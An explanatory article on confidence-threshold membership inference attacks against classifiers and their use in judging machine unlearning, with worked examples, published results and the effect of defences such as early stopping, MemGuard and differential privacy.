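# Confidence-based membership inference attacks and their use in judging machine unlearning

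## Membership inference and machine unlearning: what is being tested

A membership inference attack is a procedure for determining whether a particular example was in a machine learning model's training data. Machine unlearning, which owes much to data protection law, is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a model that has already learned from them. If a model has unlearned an example, an attack should no longer identify that example as training data, so researchers use membership inference attacks to judge unlearning methods. One common attack, also among the simplest, classifies an example as training data whenever the model gives the example's correct label a probability at or above a set threshold.

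### A small image classifier

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each is 32 by 32 pixels and belongs to one of ten classes, such as cat, dog or ship. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, the paper that brought membership inference to machine learning classifiers, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a small neural network on portions of this collection. Its two convolutional layers pick out local patterns in the image, a layer of 128 units combines them, and a final "softmax" layer converts ten raw scores, one per class, into probabilities. The softmax layer raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives ten positive numbers that add up to 1. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

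Suppose the input is a photograph of a cat, and the network gives 0.85 to "cat", 0.10 to "dog" and shares the remaining 0.05 among the other eight classes. The model's confidence on this photograph is 0.85, the probability of the correct label. Had the network given 0.85 to "dog" and 0.10 to "cat", the confidence would be 0.10, however decided the prediction looked. (Shokri and colleagues use "confidence values" more loosely, for all ten probabilities.)

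The usual measure of error for training classifiers is the cross-entropy loss. It multiplies the natural logarithm of each class probability by 1 for the correct class and by 0 for every other class, adds the results and reverses the sign. The loss on one example is therefore minus the logarithm of the confidence, which is the probability the model gives the correct class. Confidences of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.99 give losses of about 2.30, 0.16 and 0.01.

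The network starts with random weights, when its confidence on a typical photograph is near one in ten. The training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, draws a small batch of training photographs, computes the loss on them and calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter that loss. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and takes another batch. Shokri and colleagues allowed up to 100 passes through the training photographs. Each pass raises confidence especially on those photographs. Confidence also rises on other photographs of cats, but only to the extent that the patterns in the training set hold for cats in general.

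In one experiment, Shokri and colleagues used a Google cloud service to train a classifier on people's location records. It classified every record in its training data correctly, and 66 percent of the records outside it. A model that does much better on its training data than on fresh data of the same kind has overfitted. Overfitting is a common reason, though not the only one, why a model's outputs contain evidence of membership.

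### The membership question

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a complete record, such as a photograph with its label, and some form of access to a trained model. The attacker tries to determine whether the record was in the model's training data. Records in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. The attacker does not reconstruct unknown records from the model or learn anything new about the record's contents.

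Revealing that someone's record was in a training set can harm them because of what membership implies. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a hospital that trains a model on its own health records, so anyone in the training set was once a patient there. If the hospital built the model from patients with one disease, membership also indicates the diagnosis. Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*, trace the idea to earlier work on genomics by Homer and colleagues, which showed that published summary statistics about a set of genomes could reveal that a particular person's genome was in the set.

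Membership inference concerns only what a model reveals about members of its training set beyond what it reveals about everyone. It excludes inferences from patterns that hold for the whole population. For example, if a medical model captures a real link between a visible trait and a disease, anyone can use that link to guess at a stranger's health, whether or not the stranger's record was in the training set. Shokri and colleagues point out that no useful model can avoid this, since the purpose of training is to find such patterns.

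How much an attacker can find out depends partly on their access to the model. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) describes the two standard cases. A black-box attacker, such as a customer querying a model through a cloud service, can submit any input and read the output, but cannot see the parameters or intermediate computations. A white-box attacker has the model itself and can compute anything from it, including the activations in every hidden layer, the loss on any labelled example, and the gradient, meaning the direction and amount by which each parameter would have to change to fit that example better. Some black-box services return all the class probabilities, while others return only the predicted label. The confidence threshold attack needs only the probability of the correct label for each example, so black-box access with probabilities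 is enough.

### Shadow models

An attacker who sees a confidence of 0.93 on a photograph has to decide whether that value suggests a member or is ordinary for a non-member. The target model's training set is secret, so the attacker has no known cases to compare it with. Shokri and colleagues addressed this by having the attacker create such cases in three steps.

1. The attacker trains several imitations of the target, which they called shadow models, on data of the same kind. If the target came from a cloud service, the attacker can train the shadow models on the same service without knowing what sort of model it builds.
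2. The attacker runs each shadow model on its own training examples and on an equal number of examples that were not in its training data, and records the outputs. Because the attacker chose the training sets, every output carries a true label, "in" or "out".
3. The attacker trains a further model, the attack classifier, to tell the "in" outputs from the "out" outputs, and then applies it to the outputs of the real target.

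The method assumes that similar models trained on similar data behave alike, so that signs of membership found in the shadow models also apply to the target. For the CIFAR experiments, Shokri and colleagues trained 100 shadow models on data that did not overlap with the target's training data. They also trained a separate attack classifier for each class, because the spread of a model's output probabilities depends heavily on what is in the picture.

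The imitations can also be trained on artificial data. Shokri and colleagues generated some records from general statistics about the population. They generated others using only the target model, by altering random records until the model assigned them to a class with high probability. They warned that this second method may fail for high-resolution images, because there are too many possible inputs to search.

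Membership inference does not require a full attack classifier. The threshold attack uses shadow models only to set the threshold.

### Unlearning and the retrained model

The legal motive for unlearning comes from *Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets a person, on certain grounds, require an organisation to erase their personal data without undue delay. Deleting the data from a database is straightforward, but removing its influence from a model trained on it is harder. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board, the EU body that works for consistent application of the regulation, held that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. It also named membership inference as something an outsider might achieve in realistic scenarios.

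A competition at the 2023 NeurIPS machine learning conference turned this into a concrete task. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the competition. A model is trained to predict people's ages from photographs of their faces. Some of the people in the training set then ask for their data to be deleted, and the contestants have to remove the influence of those photographs without making the model worse for everyone else. More than 1,100 teams entered.

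An unlearning task divides the data into three parts. The forget set contains the training examples to be removed, and the retained set contains those that stay. The test set contains examples of the same kind that were never in the training data.

What counts as success depends a good deal on how the forget set was chosen. *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) separates random data forgetting from class-wise forgetting. Removing 5,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs at random leaves roughly 4,500 cats in the retained set. A model trained on those will still recognise most of the removed cats, just as it recognises most cats in the test set, so good performance on the forget set is no sign that unlearning has failed. If the whole cat class is removed instead, a model trained on the remaining photographs has seen no examples labelled "cat", and its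 confidence in that label should be close to zero on every cat, whether removed or never used in training. Class-wise forgetting is therefore far easier to observe than random forgetting, which requires a fine adjustment that affects particular photographs.

In both scenarios the reference point is the retrained model, which starts from fresh random weights and learns only from the retained set. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, explain why nothing less is fully convincing. Nobody has an efficient way to calculate how one example affected the parameters of a deep network. We also can't simply subtract the example's contribution, because each training step starts from the result of all the earlier ones, so a photograph used in the first pass affects every later update. Retraining avoids these problems because the removed data had no part in producing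 the new model, which Bourtoule and colleagues regard as a certificate for the person who asked for deletion.

There is a complication, since training is partly random. Two runs on identical data, with different starting weights or a different order of batches, end in different parameters. Bourtoule and colleagues accordingly define unlearning by distributions: the range of models that training followed by unlearning could produce, with their probabilities, must be identical to the range that training without the example could produce. Triantafillou and colleagues use a version that allows for degrees. An algorithm achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models,

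Pr[retrained model in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model in R] + δ,

and the same inequality holds with the two models exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero the distributions coincide and unlearning is exact. When both are small, no test of any kind can reliably tell an unlearned model from a retrained one.

Retraining is expensive. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of over 100 million dollars for training GPT-4, and deletion requests can arrive at any time. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the amount of retraining by splitting the training data into separate portions, training one model on each and letting the models vote, so that a deletion affects only one model. This method is still exact, but the time it saves varies. On a dataset of shopping records, it handled eight requests 4.63 times faster than full retraining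 and lost under two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection, the speed-up was 1.36 times. If the requests are spread over all the portions, every model needs retraining.

Most research has therefore gone into approximate methods, which adjust the existing model. One method briefly continues training on the retained set alone, with the expectation that the model will lose what it learned from the forget set. Another, gradient ascent, updates the model to increase its loss on the forget set. In Jia and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10, the first took about 6 percent of the time of retraining and the second about 2 percent. Neither method guarantees that the forget set's influence is gone, so the resulting model has to be tested. Jia and colleagues add that the results of approximate methods can depend heavily on how they are tuned, and that a method may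 do well by one criterion and badly by another.

### Why membership inference suggests itself

The most direct test would compare the unlearned model's parameters with those of a retrained model, but Hayes and colleagues give good reasons against it. It is unclear how close the two sets of parameters would need to be. Reordering the units inside a network moves its parameters a long way without changing any output. Retraining twice on the same data also produces two different sets of parameters. Comparing whole distributions of models accounts for this randomness, but it requires retraining and unlearning many times, which takes a lot of compute.

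Comparing outputs is more practical, and membership inference is an existing way to do it. For a model retrained without the forget set, the examples in that set are non-members. If unlearning has worked, an attack on the unlearned model should be unable to distinguish the forgotten examples from examples the model never had. If the attack can still tell them apart, some of their influence remains. The test is also directly relevant to people who request deletion, because they may be worried that others could discover their presence in the data.

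Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) observe in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* that an attacker using membership inference wants a high success rate on the removed examples, whereas someone using it to evaluate an unlearning method hopes for a low one. The evaluator is also usually in a stronger position than the attacker, often with white-box access to the model.

Standard membership inference attacks are an imperfect test of unlearning. They separate examples that were in the training data from examples that were not, but a forgotten example is one the model learned from before an adjustment meant to undo the effect. Hayes and colleagues therefore argue that attacks need adapting before they can be used to judge unlearning. They also stress that the failure of a weak attack is weak evidence of unlearning, since a better attack might have succeeded. *Rectifying Privacy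 and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) distinguishes privacy (whether an outsider can detect that the examples were once in the training data) from efficacy (whether their influence is actually gone). The two are related, but an attack measures privacy more directly than efficacy.

The simple test is still in use. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) applies Jia and colleagues' version of the confidence-based attack. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses a more demanding test that compares the unlearned model's confidence on each example with the average confidence of four models trained without the forget set, but it keeps a simple loss threshold as a second check.

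## The confidence threshold attack, step by step

To test one example, the attacker sends the input x to the model, reads the probability that comes back for the correct label y, and compares it with a value τ (tau) chosen in advance. If F(x) is the full list of class probabilities and F(x)_y is the entry for the correct label, the rule is:

classify (x, y) as a member if F(x)_y ≥ τ, and as a non-member otherwise.

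This rule classifies the cat photograph, which has a confidence of 0.85, as a member if τ is 0.80 and as a non-member if τ is 0.90. The attack needs one query and one comparison per example. It works to the extent that training has pushed confidence closer to 1 on members than on other examples. It makes mistakes in both directions, since a model can be 99 percent confident about an easy photograph it has never seen and 60 percent confident about a hard one from its training set. The choice of τ sets the trade-off between these two kinds of mistake.

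### The same rule as a cut-off on the loss

Many papers describe this attack as a threshold on the loss. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy it is the same attack. The loss on one example is −ln F(x)_y, and the logarithm always rises when the number inside it rises, so

F(x)_y ≥ τ exactly when −ln F(x)_y ≤ −ln τ.

A confidence threshold of 0.80 is therefore equivalent to a loss cut-off of about 0.22, and a loss cut-off of 0.50 corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 0.61. The two versions classify every example identically, so any result about one holds for the other.

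The loss version came first. Yeom and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, began with models that predict a number, such as the dose of the drug warfarin that a patient needs. Their attacker compares the model's prediction with the true value and works out whether an error of that size is more likely for a member or for a non-member. Suppose the errors in both groups follow a normal curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of σ_S for members and a larger one, σ_D, for everyone else. The members' curve is higher near zero and lower in the tails, and the two curves cross where the size of the error is

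σ_D × √( 2 ln(σ_D/σ_S) / ((σ_D/σ_S)² − 1) ).

An error below the crossing point suggests membership. If non-members' errors are spread twice as widely as members', the crossing point is about 1.36 times σ_S. An attacker who knows only σ_S can use it as the cut-off, which the crossing point approaches as the two spreads become equal. In the experiments, this cruder cut-off sometimes did better than the calculated crossing point. The real errors on training data had a taller peak at zero than a normal curve, which favours a lower cut-off.

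Yeom and colleagues then applied the idea to image classifiers, using the cross-entropy loss in place of the error. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, stated the rule in terms of confidence. They used it to study classifiers trained to withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly altered to cause a wrong prediction. With the best threshold, the attack was 57.4 percent accurate on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which had 100 percent accuracy on its training data and 95 percent on test data. The attack was 74.9 percent accurate on a classifier of the same design with one form of adversarial training. Adversarial training makes the model fit a small region around each training image as well as the image itself, which increases the influence of the training data.

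Around 23 percent of the ordinary classifier's training and test examples had a loss of zero, meaning a confidence of 1, so no threshold can separate members from non-members among those examples.

### Setting the threshold from the average training loss

Using the model's average training loss as the threshold takes the fewest resources. Developers often publish this figure, and when they do, the attacker needs no extra data or models. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) therefore rates the attack's resource demands as low, and those of 8 of the 13 attacks it reviews as high.

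This method has the advantage of adjusting the threshold to the model. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers of the same design with and without extra measures against overfitting. The average training loss was 0.1351 with the measures and 0.0032 without them, giving confidence thresholds of 0.874 and 0.997. A confidence of 0.95 would therefore count as evidence of membership for a model trained with the measures, but as evidence against membership for one trained without them.

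The average is a lenient cut-off, however. When Yeom and colleagues tried it on small convolutional networks, it identified more than 99 percent of members on each of three image datasets. Nearly all the training examples must therefore have had a loss below the average, with a few very high losses pulling the average up. Many non-members also had a loss below the average. Precision, the share of examples classified as members that really were members, was 87.4 percent on CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes), 69.4 percent on CIFAR-10 and 50.5 percent on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Jebreel and colleagues calculated from these figures that the false-positive rates were about 14, 44 and 97 percent, which means the attack classified almost everything in MNIST as a member.

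### Setting the threshold from a shadow model

An attacker with suitable data can instead learn the threshold from a shadow model. In Song and Mittal's version, the attacker trains one shadow model, chooses the τ that best separates that model's members from its non-members, and applies the same τ to the target model.

Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that the shadow model's confidences are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.60 on five members, and 0.98, 0.85, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.10 on five non-members. Four candidate thresholds give these results:

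| Threshold | Members at or above it | Non-members at or above it | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 70% |
| 0.90 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 80% |
| 0.97 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 70% |
| 0.99 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 60% |

An attacker who wants the most correct guesses would choose a threshold of 0.90. One who needs to avoid false accusations would choose 0.99, even though that means finding only one member in five. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) formalises this more cautious choice. The attacker first fixes a tolerable false-positive rate α, then sets the loss cut-off so that at most a share α of non-members fall below it.

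An attacker can also estimate a threshold without a shadow model. Salem and colleagues (2018), in *ML-Leaks*, query the target model on random data points, which are presumably not in its training set, and set the threshold near the top of the resulting confidence values. Their rule uses the model's highest class probability, regardless of class, so the attacker does not need the correct label.

A threshold learned on one model may not suit another, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) proposes trying out thresholds on some of the shadow models, which serve as simulated targets. For several attacks on models trained on graph data, the thresholds needed for false-positive rates of 1 and 0.1 percent varied comparatively little across ten targets. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues got worse results when they aimed for a rate of 0.001 percent.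 They tested an attack that fits its score to each example, using 256 shadow models, and set the threshold for each target to the median of the thresholds from the other 255. On CIFAR-10 models with measures against overfitting, the false-positive rate averaged 0.033 percent, over thirty times the intended rate, and varied widely between targets. So few non-members lie at that extreme that a small difference between models moves the threshold a long way. Thresholds for a rate of 0.1 percent were much steadier. A threshold chosen for overall accuracy depends on the bulk of the examples, so it should transfer more easily, though these experiments did not test that directly.

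### Choosing the best threshold with membership known

Someone who already knows which examples are members can try every τ on the target model itself and keep the most accurate one. Song and colleagues did this in their study of adversarial training, choosing the τ that maximises the difference between the shares of training and test examples with confidence at or above τ. They describe the result as a worst-case estimate of the risk, and note that a real adversary could learn the threshold from shadow models.

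An outside attacker cannot set a threshold this way, because doing so requires the membership information that the attack is meant to infer. The model's developer and a researcher testing an unlearning method do have that information. For them, the worst case is often the useful figure because it does not depend on how well an attacker guesses τ. However, it is the worst case only for this rule, and an attack that uses other information could do better.

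The estimate can also be too high. The best τ on a finite sample partly reflects chance differences between the two groups, so it will usually score slightly above 50 percent even when the model reveals nothing about membership. The effect is small when τ is chosen to maximize accuracy on thousands of examples, but it becomes serious at very low false-positive rates. When Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues set thresholds on the target's own data, aiming for a rate of 0.001 percent, the attacks they tested made no false positives and appeared to have perfect precision. They attribute this to the threshold overfitting to the target. Choosing τ on one set of examples and measuring the attack on another would avoid the problem.

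### A separate threshold for each class

A model can be much more confident about some classes than others. If it typically gives unseen examples of an easy class a confidence of 0.97 and training examples of a hard class only 0.80, then a single threshold of 0.90 misclassifies most of both groups. Song and Mittal therefore replaced τ with τ_y, a threshold that depends on the correct label. The attacker divides the shadow model's examples by class and finds the best threshold for each.

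They measured the gain on Texas100, a dataset of hospital discharge records used to train models to predict which of 100 common procedures a patient had. The training set contained 10,000 records. With no defence, replacing the single threshold with class-specific ones raised attack accuracy from 64.7 to 67.8 percent. On a model whose training had stopped early, the same change raised it from 55.8 to 59.4 percent.

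The improvement fits with their finding that, on a Texas100 model, members were easier to identify in classes with a larger gap between training and test performance, with a correlation of 0.94. However, splitting the data by class means each threshold is chosen from fewer examples, so the best threshold for a class may partly reflect chance. In their experiments, Texas100 has about 100 examples per class, and Location30, a smaller dataset of people's location check-ins, has about 33.

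Class-specific thresholds still treat all photographs of cats alike, whether easy or hard. Stronger attacks fit a threshold or score to each individual example.

### Correctness, entropy and modified entropy

Researchers have tried other one-number summaries of a prediction in place of the confidence. The simplest is whether the prediction is right:

classify (x, y) as a member if the class with the highest probability is y.

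*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) calls this the gap attack, because its accuracy depends only on the gap between the model's accuracy on training data and on other data. It needs no threshold or probabilities. But it treats a cat recognised with a confidence of 0.51 the same as one recognised with 0.99, so it ignores most of the information the confidence rule uses.

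Another candidate is the entropy of the prediction, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σ F(x)_i ln F(x)_i, summed over all classes i.

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. Since training pushes predictions on members towards a single class, the attacker classifies an example as a member if its entropy is at or below a threshold. The formula's weakness is that it does not include the correct label. If the photograph shows a cat, a prediction that gives all the probability to "dog" has zero entropy, just like one that gives it all to "cat". But if the model fits its training data well, a confident mistake is strong evidence that the photograph was not in that data.

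Song and Mittal wanted a measure that falls as the probability of the correct label rises, and rises with the probability of any wrong label. Their modified entropy is

M = −(1 − F(x)_y) ln F(x)_y − Σ F(x)_i ln(1 − F(x)_i), with the sum over the wrong classes only.

Again, a low value indicates a member. For a photograph of a cat and three possible predictions, with all other classes at zero, the measures work out as follows:

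| Prediction | Confidence | Entropy | Modified entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat 0.98, dog 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.098 | 0.0008 |
| cat 0.60, dog 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.409 |
| cat 0.02, dog 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.098 | 7.67 |

Entropy gives the confident mistake the same score as the confident correct answer and ranks both as more likely members than the hesitant correct answer. Modified entropy ranks the confident mistake as the least likely member by a wide margin, as the confidence rule does. It differs from the confidence rule only because it also depends on how the remaining probability is distributed. If the 0.40 in the middle row were spread evenly over nine wrong classes, the confidence would still be 0.60, but the modified entropy would fall from 0.409 to about 0.22.

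That extra information is worth little in practice. Song and Mittal's attack accuracies on models without a defence, using class-specific thresholds where the rule has one, were:

| Dataset | Model's test accuracy | Correctness | Confidence | Entropy | Modified entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.0% | 58.5% | 73.7% | 73.3% | 73.6% |
| Purchase100 | 80.9% | 59.5% | 67.1% | 65.7% | 67.1% |
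| Location30 | 60.7% | 68.7% | 76.3% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| Texas100 | 52.3% | 64.4% | 67.8% | 60.2% | 67.7% |

Confidence and modified entropy perform almost equally well except on Location30. Plain entropy performs about as well as they do on the two datasets where the model makes few mistakes on unseen examples, but much worse on the two where it makes many. This is expected, because plain entropy doesn't take into account whether the model's answer is correct. On Texas100, the correctness rule reaches 64.4 percent, nearly matching the 64.7 percent of a single confidence threshold, so most of what the threshold detected could have come from the model getting more training examples right than unseen ones.

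### What the attacker needs

The confidence rule requires the correct label. An attacker can usually label a photograph, but Salem and colleagues point out that labels are hard to obtain in some settings, such as biomedical ones. Without the label, the attacker has to use the highest probability or the entropy instead, and under either measure, a confident mistake looks like a sign of membership.

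Setting τ from a shadow model also requires data resembling the target's training data. An attacker who has the published training loss does not need such data, but must accept the lenient cut-off described above.

Finally, the attacker needs the probabilities, which many products built on a classifier have no reason to display. A service can return only the predicted label, or it can distort the probabilities without changing the label. A defence called MemGuard distorts them by adding carefully chosen noise to each output. In Choquette-Choo and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, MemGuard reduced the accuracy of an attack based on the full set of probabilities from 88.1 percent to 50.0 percent, the level of guessing. The gap attack, which relies only on whether the predicted label is correct, stayed at 83.5 percent because the noise never changes that label.

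As a substitute for the missing confidence score, Choquette-Choo and colleagues also measured how far they had to alter an image before its predicted label changed. They classified the image as a member if that distance exceeded a threshold. This attack reached 88.0 percent accuracy with or without MemGuard, but it needs many queries per image, while the confidence rule needs only one.

Song and Mittal attacked MemGuard with the confidence rule. They trained their shadow models with the same defence so that the thresholds allowed for the noise. Attack accuracy was 69.1 percent on Location30, down from 76.3 percent without the defence, and 74.1 percent on a Texas100 model, down from 79.0 percent. The correctness rule was 68.7 and 74.2 percent accurate on the same models. MemGuard had therefore removed nearly all the evidence of membership in the probabilities except whether the prediction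 was right, which it cannot change.

### What weakens the signal

Changes to training can reduce the difference in how the model treats members and non-members, whereas hiding probabilities leaves the model unchanged. The simplest change is early stopping, which ends training before the model fits its training data so closely. On Purchase100, a dataset of shopping records, early stopping lowered the training accuracy of Song and Mittal's model from 99.8 to 92.9 percent, its test accuracy from 80.9 to 76.4 percent, and the confidence attack's accuracy from 67.1 to 59.2 percent. A purpose-built defence, which penalises the model during training whenever an attack classifier succeeds, did no better. The confidence attack was 59.4 percent accurate against it, and the model's test accuracy was about the same as with early stopping.

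Other measures weaken the attack with less loss of accuracy or none. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues combined random alterations of the training images with dropout, which switches off random units during training, and a stronger penalty on large weights. They measured the threshold attack by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 50 percent. On CIFAR-10 the AUC fell from 60.0 to 56.2 percent, while test accuracy rose slightly. Starting from a different network already trained on ImageNet reduced the AUC further, to 53.1 percent, and raised test accuracy from 93.6 to 97.0 percent. On CIFAR-100 the AUC fell from 69.9 to below 59 percent. More training data also helps. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that all their attacks weakened steadily as the training set grew.

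Differential privacy goes further by guaranteeing a limit on how much any one example can change the outcome of training, usually by adding random noise. The parameter ε sets how strict the limit is. Yeom and colleagues proved that for any membership attack on a model trained this way, the true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most e^ε − 1. This bound is about 10.5 percentage points when ε is 0.1, but it exceeds 100 points once ε reaches 0.7 and so no longer limits the attack. Song and Mittal caution that small values of ε significantly reduce accuracy.

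On a model like the pretrained CIFAR-10 classifier, the threshold attack can barely distinguish members from non-members even before unlearning, so its failure on the forget set afterwards would be very little evidence that unlearning had worked. Much of the attack's reputation also comes from models that overfit heavily. Jebreel and colleagues could find training and test accuracy for 37 combinations of attack and dataset, and in 27 of them the model's training accuracy was more than ten percentage points above its test accuracy.

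## What attack accuracy between 50 and 100 percent means

Researchers usually measure attack accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members. Song and Mittal, for example, draw each example from the training set or the test set with equal probability, which makes the attacker as uncertain as possible at the start. An attacker who ignores the model and guesses is right half the time, so 50 percent is the baseline for judging an attack.

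On members, the attack is right as often as its true-positive rate. On non-members, it is right whenever it avoids a false positive. With equal numbers of each, the overall accuracy is the average of the two:

attack accuracy = ½ × (true-positive rate + 1 − false-positive rate).

Suppose an attacker tests 10 members and 10 non-members, and the model's confidence is at or above the threshold for 8 of the members and 5 of the non-members. The true-positive rate is 80 percent and the false-positive rate is 50 percent. The attack is right about those 8 members and the other 5 non-members, so its accuracy is 13 out of 20, or 65 percent.

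In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom and colleagues use a related measure, the advantage, on which guessing scores zero:

advantage = 2 × (attack accuracy − 0.5) = true-positive rate − false-positive rate.

The advantage in the example is 30 percent. Someone who knew the right answer in 30 percent of cases and tossed a coin for the rest would also reach 65 percent accuracy (30 percent plus half of the remaining 70 percent). Advantage also makes small differences near the bottom of the scale easier to judge. For example, an increase in accuracy from 55 to 60 percent doubles the advantage from 10 to 20 percent.

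### The best threshold

Let M(τ) be the share of members with a confidence below τ, and N(τ) the same share for non-members. These are the cumulative distributions of confidence in the two groups. The true-positive rate is 1 − M(τ) and the false-positive rate is 1 − N(τ), so the advantage at τ is N(τ) − M(τ). The most accurate threshold is the one where this gap is widest:

best attack accuracy = ½ + ½ × the largest value of N(τ) − M(τ).

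In the earlier example with ten shadow-model confidences, the best threshold was 0.90. One of the five members and four of the five non-members were below it. That gap of 60 percentage points gives the 80 percent accuracy in the table.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap, in either direction, between two cumulative distributions. *Déjà Vu* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2018) used it to compare how confident image classifiers were on different sets of photographs, though it measured confidence by the highest class probability rather than the probability of the correct label.

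### The link to the generalisation gap

The accuracy of the correctness rule, which calls an example a member if the model classifies it correctly, follows from two figures that developers often publish. Its true-positive rate is the model's accuracy on its training data, and its false-positive rate is the model's accuracy on test data. Choquette-Choo and colleagues accordingly give its accuracy as

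½ + ½ × (training accuracy − test accuracy).

The rule's advantage therefore equals the generalisation gap, which is the model's training accuracy minus its test accuracy. Yeom and colleagues proved a more general version for any loss with an upper limit. If an attacker answers "non-member" with probability proportional to the loss, the advantage is the average loss on fresh data minus the average loss on training data, divided by that limit.

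Song and Mittal's Purchase100 model has a training accuracy of 99.8 percent and a test accuracy of 80.9 percent. From this 18.9-point gap, the formula predicts an attack accuracy of 59.45 percent, and they measured 59.5 percent. The match is less exact on Location30, where the formula predicts 69.7 percent and they report 68.7 percent.

This makes the correctness rule a useful baseline for the confidence rule. On Purchase100, the confidence rule was 67.1 percent accurate, an advantage of 34.2 percent, and the correctness rule accounts for 18.9 points of that advantage. On the CIFAR-100 model, the confidence rule's advantage was 47.4 percent and the correctness rule accounts for 17.0 points, so most of the signal there came from how confident the model was, beyond whether it was right.

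A model's training and test accuracy can be close even when its confidence on the two sets differs greatly. The ordinary CIFAR-10 models that Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues trained were 99.9 percent accurate on training data and 93.6 percent on test data, so the correctness rule would be right only about 53 percent of the time. But their average test loss was 71 times their average training loss. Measures against overfitting cut that ratio to 1.9. In these experiments, the success of a stronger attack closely tracked the loss ratio, while the gap between training and test accuracy did not show how vulnerable a model was.

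A model can reveal membership without overfitting, so a small generalisation gap does not rule out leaks. Yeom and colleagues showed this with a training procedure that deliberately leaks membership. For each training example, it uses secret keys to generate extra inputs with random-looking labels, and trains the model on those as well. An attacker who has the keys can regenerate the extra inputs for any example and check whether the model returns the expected labels. The model behaves almost normally on ordinary inputs, but the attacker can identify its training examples almost perfectly. This requires a dishonest developer, so it gives little indication of how often such leaks occur.

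### CIFAR-10 models from 2019

The 2019 study of adversarial training by Song and colleagues shows where some real models fall on the scale. They compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with three trained to resist adversarial examples. The first was trained only on images altered, within a fixed limit, to raise the model's loss. The second method replaced the fixed limit with a penalty on the size of the alteration. The third model was trained on the original images, with a penalty whenever its output changed between the original and altered versions.

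The table gives the confidence rule's accuracy at its best threshold, on both the original and altered images. The formula above gives the values in the correctness rule's column.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Correctness rule | Confidence rule | Confidence rule, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 95.01% | 52.5% | 57.43% | 50.86% |
| Altered images only | 99.99% | 87.25% | 56.4% | 74.89% | 75.67% |
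| Penalty on size of alteration | 100% | 90.10% | 55.0% | 67.16% | 64.24% |
| Penalty on change in output | 99.50% | 87.99% | 55.8% | 61.18% | 67.08% |

At 57.43 percent accuracy, the attack on the ordinary model has an advantage of 14.86 percent and misclassifies about 43 of every 100 images. At 74.89 percent accuracy, the advantage is 49.78 percent, more than three times as large, and the attack misclassifies about 25 of every 100.

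The robust model's lower test accuracy explains little of this increase, since the correctness rule would reach only 56.4 percent on that model. The generalisation gap is much larger on altered images, because the model became robust mainly around the images it was trained on. It classified 96.08 percent of altered training images correctly, but only 46.61 percent of altered test images. An attack that only checked whether the model classified the altered image correctly would therefore be 74.7 percent accurate.

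The increase was smaller on the study's other two datasets. The highest attack accuracy rose from 55.85 to 68.83 percent on photographs of faces, and from 57.12 to 64.49 percent on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. All these figures apply to the particular models tested at the time.

### Unequal groups and false alarms

If 90 percent of the examples in a test are members, an attack that always answers "member" is 90 percent accurate without using the model. Its true-positive and false-positive rates are both 100 percent, so the formula for equal groups correctly gives it an accuracy of 50 percent.

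CIFAR's standard split has five training images for every test image, so always answering "member" is 83.3 percent accurate. Rezaei and Liu (2021), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, trained attack classifiers on the output probabilities of publicly available CIFAR-100 models and tested them at this ratio. Against a DenseNet model, the attack was 87.74 percent accurate. It recognised 98.29 percent of members but also labelled 65 percent of non-members as members. Giving the two groups equal weight reduces its accuracy to 66.65 percent. Against a ResNet model, the attack was 79.13 percent accurate, which is worse than always answering "member".

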